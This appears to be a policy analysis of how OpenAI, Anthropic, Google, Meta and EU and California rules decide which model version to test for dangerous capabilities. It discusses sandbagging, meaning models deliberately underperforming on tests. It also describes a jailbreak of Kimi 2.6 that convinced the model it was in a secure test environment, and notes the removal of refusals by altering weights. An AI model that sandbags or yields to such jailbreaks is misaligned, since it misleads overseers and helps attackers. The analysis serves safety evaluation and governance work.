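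### Why one test is only a lower bound

OpenAI regards any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because tools and methods keep improving. This doesn't conflict with its aim to approximate everything the attacker could extract, because that aim covers only the tools that exist on the day of the test.

The beta already allowed for later improvements in testing techniques. In one imagined scenario, OpenAI's testers discover a much better prompting technique and then forecast that a model still in training will reach the Critical level for hacking within six months. In version 2, OpenAI says it will keep track of new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed", but sets no schedule.

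The procedure for rating a model makes less allowance for uncertainty. OpenAI sets warning lines for its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts, but doesn't have to.

OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty of a low score into account, but the framework gives no formula for doing so and sets no minimum safety margin. When a hosted model is close to a capability threshold, the group therefore has to judge how much fine-tuning or better tools might add to the model's capabilities, often without having measured the effect of either.

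### When a change of access requires a new test

Under the framework, changes such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights can lead OpenAI to test an existing model again. The change must be significant enough that the model's earlier capability or safeguards report no longer reasonably applies, and there must be a plausible chance that the model will reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers. If it is unclear whether a change qualifies, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

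Releasing a model's weights should easily meet the first condition, because OpenAI wouldn't have designed the earlier tests or safeguards for it. It's less clear whether a fine-tuning service would. OpenAI could argue that screening customers' training data keeps the old reports valid. It could also offer the service only to people it trusts, since it lists limits on fine-tuning and releasing weights among its possible safeguards. But neither measure would show what the training could add.

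If a model is below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model (distilling means training one model to imitate another). This exemption doesn't apply if OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in ability. It wouldn't have covered GPT-5.6-Cyber, because the original model was already High.

### The response to sandbagging

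Version 2's guidance on sandbagging could also lead OpenAI to fine-tune a hosted model. OpenAI lists sandbagging as one of five "Research Categories", areas it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It suggests either using a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or adopting a conservative upper bound for what the model would have scored if it had tried.

Neither option depends on who will have access to the model. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training on one correct answer was enough to undo sandbagging, so a short fine-tuning run is an obvious way to carry out the first option.

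The second option is difficult because a deliberate mistake may look just like an honest one. OpenAI can usually recognise a refusal and count it as a correct answer, but if it did the same for every wrong answer, every model would score 100%. To get a useful upper bound, OpenAI therefore needs some evidence of how many mistakes the model made on purpose.

It is also unclear when the response would apply. OpenAI defines sandbagging as both the ability and the tendency to perform very differently on a test than under real conditions. GPT-6 Astra has shown the ability, but only when OpenAI told it to underperform, and the framework does not specify whether that is enough.

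### If another developer releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It promises to share information supporting the claim that they are stronger.

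This clause affects the safeguards but not the capability thresholds. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new open-weight model doesn't make OpenAI's next model less likely to be rated High. A fixed baseline is one remedy for many small releases adding up to a large risk.

The baseline for safeguards can still move, because each time a rival releases a less protected model, the risk that exists without OpenAI's next release rises. OpenAI may then be able to argue that weaker safeguards would add little to that risk. If it weakens them, other developers could use its decision to justify weakening their own.

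The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival has published its weights, because users can then remove its filters and refusals. Almost any working filter on a hosted OpenAI model would be more protective than that, but the condition about overall risk is more demanding.

### How OpenAI has applied the rule

OpenAI first applied the new rule in the gpt-oss experiment, and it did far more than the wording required. The framework calls for "finetuning" before OpenAI releases a model's weights, and a short, cheap training run could satisfy that requirement. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning system and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

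OpenAI reports testing the hosted GPT-6 Astra with different prompts and software tools. It mentions further fine-tuning only as something that might bring out more ability than its tests did. This testing follows the 2025 rule but would not have met the 2023 commitment.

OpenAI has followed the part about refusals less closely. It used an ordinary version of Astra in its four biology tests for the High level, although that version refused far more than a negligible share of the questions on some of them:

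| What the test covers | Warning line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 7.33 |
| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 4.01 |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely in print | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 26.67 |
| Mistakes in protocols that experts had used themselves | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 15.02 |

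The last column gives a rough lower bound on the share of questions that Astra refused or only partly answered. The ordinary o3 that OpenAI used in the gpt-oss study refused 0.7% of the time in cybersecurity, which is much easier to call negligible.

Counting refusals as correct makes it hard to tell whether a new model is more capable than the last one or refuses more. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to its safety training. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, also calls them likely artifacts of the scoring adjustment. Testing a helpful-only version would have given a clearer comparison.

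For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI followed the wording more closely and reported helpful-only scores on three of its four current tests. For the fourth, which involves a virus used in gene therapy, OpenAI gave one score for Astra in its discussion and didn't attribute it to a helpful-only version. Astra came closest to the warning line on this test, so a helpful-only result would have been especially useful.

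OpenAI now explains where many of its warning lines come from. For the three newest Critical tests, it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the resulting lines preliminary. It doesn't say how much allowance, if any, those lines make for fine-tuning or better tools.

OpenAI has loosened safeguards when testing its models' cyber abilities, which fits the aim of keeping refusals from hiding what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were running "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

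### The revision OpenAI announced in 2026

When OpenAI published version 2, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. It said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

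Astra then reached Critical before OpenAI had published a new version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it "will evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewrite was already under way. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it still linked to the April 2025 version. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

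OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the meantime and described many of them when it released Astra. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this met the condition for continuing development, because OpenAI had promised to specify safeguards that met a Critical standard but hadn't promised to publish the standard.

The August post describes new rules that would apply to a malicious fine-tuning test, though it doesn't discuss which version of a model OpenAI should test. OpenAI now requires its strictest security for all work with Astra and all cyber-related work. It also monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Training Astra to be a better hacker would therefore cost more than before but be safer.

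The new framework may also have to treat OpenAI's own staff as users. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises OpenAI's protections into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Ordinary customers get access only at the last stage, but some researchers can retrain a model long before then. If OpenAI keeps matching its tests to the expected access, and its threat model includes a malicious insider, it should test a version fine-tuned for dangerous tasks before giving those researchers access to the model, even if the weights will never leave the company.

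## What other developers' policies and the law require

Other leading developers' policies are less specific than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about which version of a model to test. The most detailed requirements outside OpenAI are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code doesn't require companies to fine-tune every model for dangerous tasks.

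The table compares four documents that were current in late 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the Code's chapter on safety and security (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements.

| Document | Must testers remove refusals? | Must they fine-tune for the dangerous task? | Which attacker and budget, and does it cover stolen weights? | What changes for open weights? |
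|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No rule | No rule | People with basic technical training for known weapons; a team with millions of dollars for new ones. Covers theft | No rule |
| Google's policy | No explicit rule, though Google assesses what a model could do without safeguards | No explicit rule | Groups with low to medium resources for biological and similar weapons; no budget. Covers theft | No extra test; Google can drop its recommended security if it judges the benefits of release greater than the risks |
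| EU Code | Testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists" | Only where this is needed to match the attacker or avoid underestimating the model | The developer chooses the attackers; no budget. Covers theft | Safeguards must suit the way the developer releases the model |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Novices for known biological and chemical threats, experts for new ones; no budget. Covers theft | Safeguards take account of the way OpenAI releases the model |

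### Anthropic tests more than its policy requires

Anthropic tests helpful-only models, but its policy doesn't require it to. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. Each report must include evidence about what the models can do and explain why Anthropic considers the risks justified. The evidence could come from a model that refuses, a helpful-only model or one with further training.

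Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific, with details such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer for later growth in the models. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from potential attackers, because new research can make a specific method outdated. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed "elicitation under attacker scenarios" as part of Anthropic's full assessments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has no equivalent requirement.

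A fixed rule can be crude, but it helps people notice when a company falls short. Anthropic's public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes the results of a 2024 compliance review. The company found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. Under the current policy, similar gaps might not break any rule.

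Anthropic could also stop testing helpful-only versions, such as the one it made of Mythos 5.1, without amending the policy. It promises to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports, but that promise doesn't cover its test methods.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy considers attackers with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it considers a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. OpenAI's attacker in the gpt-oss experiment also had a seven-figure budget, but could spend all of it on computing. Anthropic's team must pay for a whole weapons programme, so it might have much less to spend on retraining a model.

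Anthropic also recommends that once a model could help create new weapons, its developer make a strong argument that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument has to cover modified weights. A developer could rely on very good security, or use a fine-tuning test to try to show that even a retrained copy wouldn't add significantly to the risk. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

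For known weapons, Anthropic has argued that theft is a smaller concern than jailbreaks. In May 2025, it decided that its security for models that pose this risk didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on nearly every request was more likely than theft to make this possible. If so, a helpful-only test suits the main danger, because people using a jailbroken hosted model can't retrain it. The argument is weaker if a thief might publish the weights, since that would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

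### Google's two assessments

Google first assesses "inherent risk", the harm a model could contribute to without safeguards, and then the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A model that refuses requests would be a poor choice for the first assessment, but Google doesn't commit to removing refusals, and its report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Google says it seeks to use suitable software tools, computing power and "other augmentations", so that its tests reflect the systems people will probably build with the model. Those augmentations could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't mention it.

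Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It therefore tests conservatively and sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it before a model becomes dangerous. These thresholds work like the safety margin described earlier, but Google doesn't publish how large the margin is. Google makes an exception for AI research because it doubts that outsiders would try harder than it does in that area. There it may also judge a model by how much the model has sped up Google's own work.

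Google has a lot of discretion over when to retest a model. It requires a new capability assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that in February 2026, an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the policy Google published two months later, a jump of that size would probably meet the first condition, but Google would still have to decide whether better reasoning made the model more dangerous.

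Publishing the weights of a model that Google had already tested would meet neither condition, because the model itself wouldn't have changed. Google would have to reconsider its safeguards, but this rule wouldn't require it to fine-tune the model first. OpenAI lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can lead it to test a model again.

Google can also approve an open-weight release of a model that has reached a dangerous level. It normally recommends a certain standard of security for such a model's weights, but it can publish them anyway if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risk. It acknowledges that people with the weights may be able to remove any safeguard. But without a fine-tuning test, Google wouldn't know how much dangerous skill those people could add to the model, so it could underestimate the risk.

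Google bases its recommended security against weight theft partly on who would benefit from the model. It expects AI to be most helpful for making biological and similar weapons to groups with low to medium resources, and doubts that these groups could carry out a sophisticated theft. However, a more capable thief could pass the weights on to them. Google accepts that governments might want to steal the weights of models that can help with hacking, but it expects automated defences to limit the harm and doesn't think stronger security is worth slowing innovation.

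### Meta, Amazon and other developers that publish weights

According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply whether Meta publishes a model's weights, offers the model through an API or keeps it closed. This is demanding if it means every release must reach the same low level of risk, because an open-weight model must reach it without monitoring or account bans. But the same tests would not suit every release, because Meta would have to either fine-tune its hosted models as well as its open-weight ones or skip fine-tuning for open-weight models, where it matters most.

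Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers attacks by governments as well as by other groups. Some of these attackers could do far more retraining than OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

In July 2026, Meta (2026) reported that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model. The result before safeguards would matter more if a developer planned to publish such a model's weights. Meta calls this result "pre-mitigation", but its earlier tests "without guardrails" showed that such a label doesn't necessarily mean the model had stopped refusing.

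Other developers' policies vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies dealt with capability elicitation before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The list includes Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, but not NVIDIA, which also publishes weights and had a safety policy. Some listed companies, such as Google, have not promised to fine-tune their test models.

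The Future of Life Institute found no published policy for three of the companies it rated in late 2025. Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish the weights of an advanced model. They propose letting developers be more open with a model only after a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that it is safe.

Published fine-tuning tests are rarer than policies. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such test on a frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Paskov and colleagues' review of testing practices ended in April 2026, so it does not cover newer models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

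#### What outside testers can add

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but they often test only its refusals. For example, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks, but this finding doesn't show how much more dangerous the model could become with specialist training.

The security company Mindgard jailbroke another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. According to CBS News, its researcher interfered with the instructions that govern how the model responds and convinced the model that it was in a secure test environment. Kimi then produced dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks. It also set up an assistant with even fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. The process took a week. Mindgard told Moonshot about the jailbreak but received no reply.

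Mindgard's test is good evidence that Kimi's refusals were weak, but it is a poor measure of how much the model could help an attacker, because a detailed answer can still be wrong. An attacker with the weights wouldn't need the jailbreak, because they could alter the weights to remove the refusals. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models altered in this way.

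Outside testers could fine-tune these models themselves, but few could match the budget and training tools that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. They also usually get an open-weight model when everyone else does, which is too late to stop its release. Defenders can still use their results to prepare, and developers can use them in decisions about the next model.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe, even if they are based elsewhere. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

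Companies have to comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. Companies that don't follow it have to prove their compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

#### Matching the attacker

A company that signs the Code must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities. The Code gives fine-tuning as one example, alongside better prompts, more computing power and software tools. The company must at least match what the attackers in its risk scenarios could get out of the model. It must also test the model with tools similar to those it expects people to use.

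This resembles the rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and leads to similar results. A helpful-only model may fairly approximate what a criminal could get from the model with only an account on a hosted service. The company also has to fine-tune the model if it plans to publish the weights or if one of its scenarios involves a thief who could retrain a stolen copy.

Developers write these scenarios themselves, so they have some room to choose an easier test. But the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's vulnerability to theft and to the removal of safeguards, and the way the company releases it. Signatories take these sources into account when they work out which risks their model poses. Unless its security was very strong, a signatory would have trouble justifying a set of scenarios in which nobody steals the weights.

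The Code may also call for some fine-tuning of hosted models. It requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms during testing, whatever access its users will have. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, a short training run on correct answers undid sandbagging. A similar run could be a sensible way to meet this requirement, even if a full-scale attack like the one on gpt-oss would be excessive.

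#### Access to a helpful-only model

Under the Code, a company's testers should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Even if a company has no helpful-only version, it must give testers enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Making a helpful-only version will often be the simplest way to do that.

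Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to both the most capable public version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Under the Code, outsiders can therefore compare versions, as SecureBio did when it found weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

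Testers also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about 16 business days before its release. OpenAI's own testers may have had longer, and the Code doesn't make 20 days a strict minimum. But outside evaluators with only a few weeks probably can't gather specialist data, fine-tune a model and repeat their tests.

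#### Safety margins and safeguards

Companies that sign the Code must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but the company has to give details of it in a report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. So the AI Office can ask how much a developer allowed for fine-tuning, even when the public can't see the answer.

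How a company releases a model also affects which safeguards it needs and how well they must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Strong filters may be enough for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, but a company releasing an open-weight model has to consider what happens when users retrain it. One option in the Code is to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later.

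Following the logic of marginal risk, the Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so many hosted models could qualify within a year. Before relying on the exemption, a developer should check how both models perform after fine-tuning, because the one that is weaker as released might become the more dangerous one.

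Signatories must also describe how and why they changed their safety frameworks with each update. OpenAI published its 2025 list of changes, which omitted the new limit on fine-tuning tests, before the Code came out. A signatory that made a similar change to the framework it uses to follow the Code would have to record it.

### California's law and what companies put in writing

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish details of how they try to prevent public safety risks (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). The law doesn't specify which version of a model they should test. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its published framework.

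This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they put in that framework. A precise promise to fine-tune every open-weight model would be easier to enforce than a general promise to use good tests. Companies can keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

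OpenAI similarly names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, but continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework contains the rule about using a model that almost never refuses. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art tests based on its threat models, but doesn't mention refusals or fine-tuning. If OpenAI tested only a model that refused, it might break its own policy without clearly breaking the framework it wrote for California.

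The governance framework's threshold for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But its levels for biological and chemical weapons closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so the lower threshold doesn't necessarily lead to stricter tests.

Under the governance framework, OpenAI will also reassess a released model and update its report to the EU if further training significantly changes the model's abilities and undermines OpenAI's reasons for accepting its risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also consider an update every six months, unless it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. These rules should apply if OpenAI itself trains a released model to be better at hacking. They are less useful for open-weight models, because OpenAI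 may never learn how other people have retrained them.

For the EU, the governance framework is only a public summary. Signatories must give the AI Office their full safety frameworks, so OpenAI may have told the office more about which model versions it tests.

The US government's standards agency, NIST, also offers voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, including misuse. OpenAI says that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has informed its approach. Anthropic has proposed a national law that would require companies to publish summaries of their tests and make it illegal to lie about whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic wants the standards to stay flexible, so such a law probably wouldn't specify which version of a model to test either.

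### Who checks

The companies do most of the checking under their own policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI.

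Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. This check could easily miss a poor choice of test model, because the policy has no rule about which version to test.

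GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the Risk Reports a gain in transparency but says they still largely depend on Anthropic's own account. Similarly, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

These arrangements are weakest when people disagree about what a policy means. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had to apply certain safeguards against a model acting on its own. OpenAI said its policy was ambiguous, while Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that it was not. No independent body could settle the question before the model's release. A similar dispute could arise over OpenAI's phrase "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals".

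The AI Office is in a stronger position because it receives signatories' full frameworks and model reports, and because in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. But checking a claim about elicitation takes people who understand how to fine-tune a model and what a realistic attacker could do. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led work on the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They said its employees were exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier AI developments.
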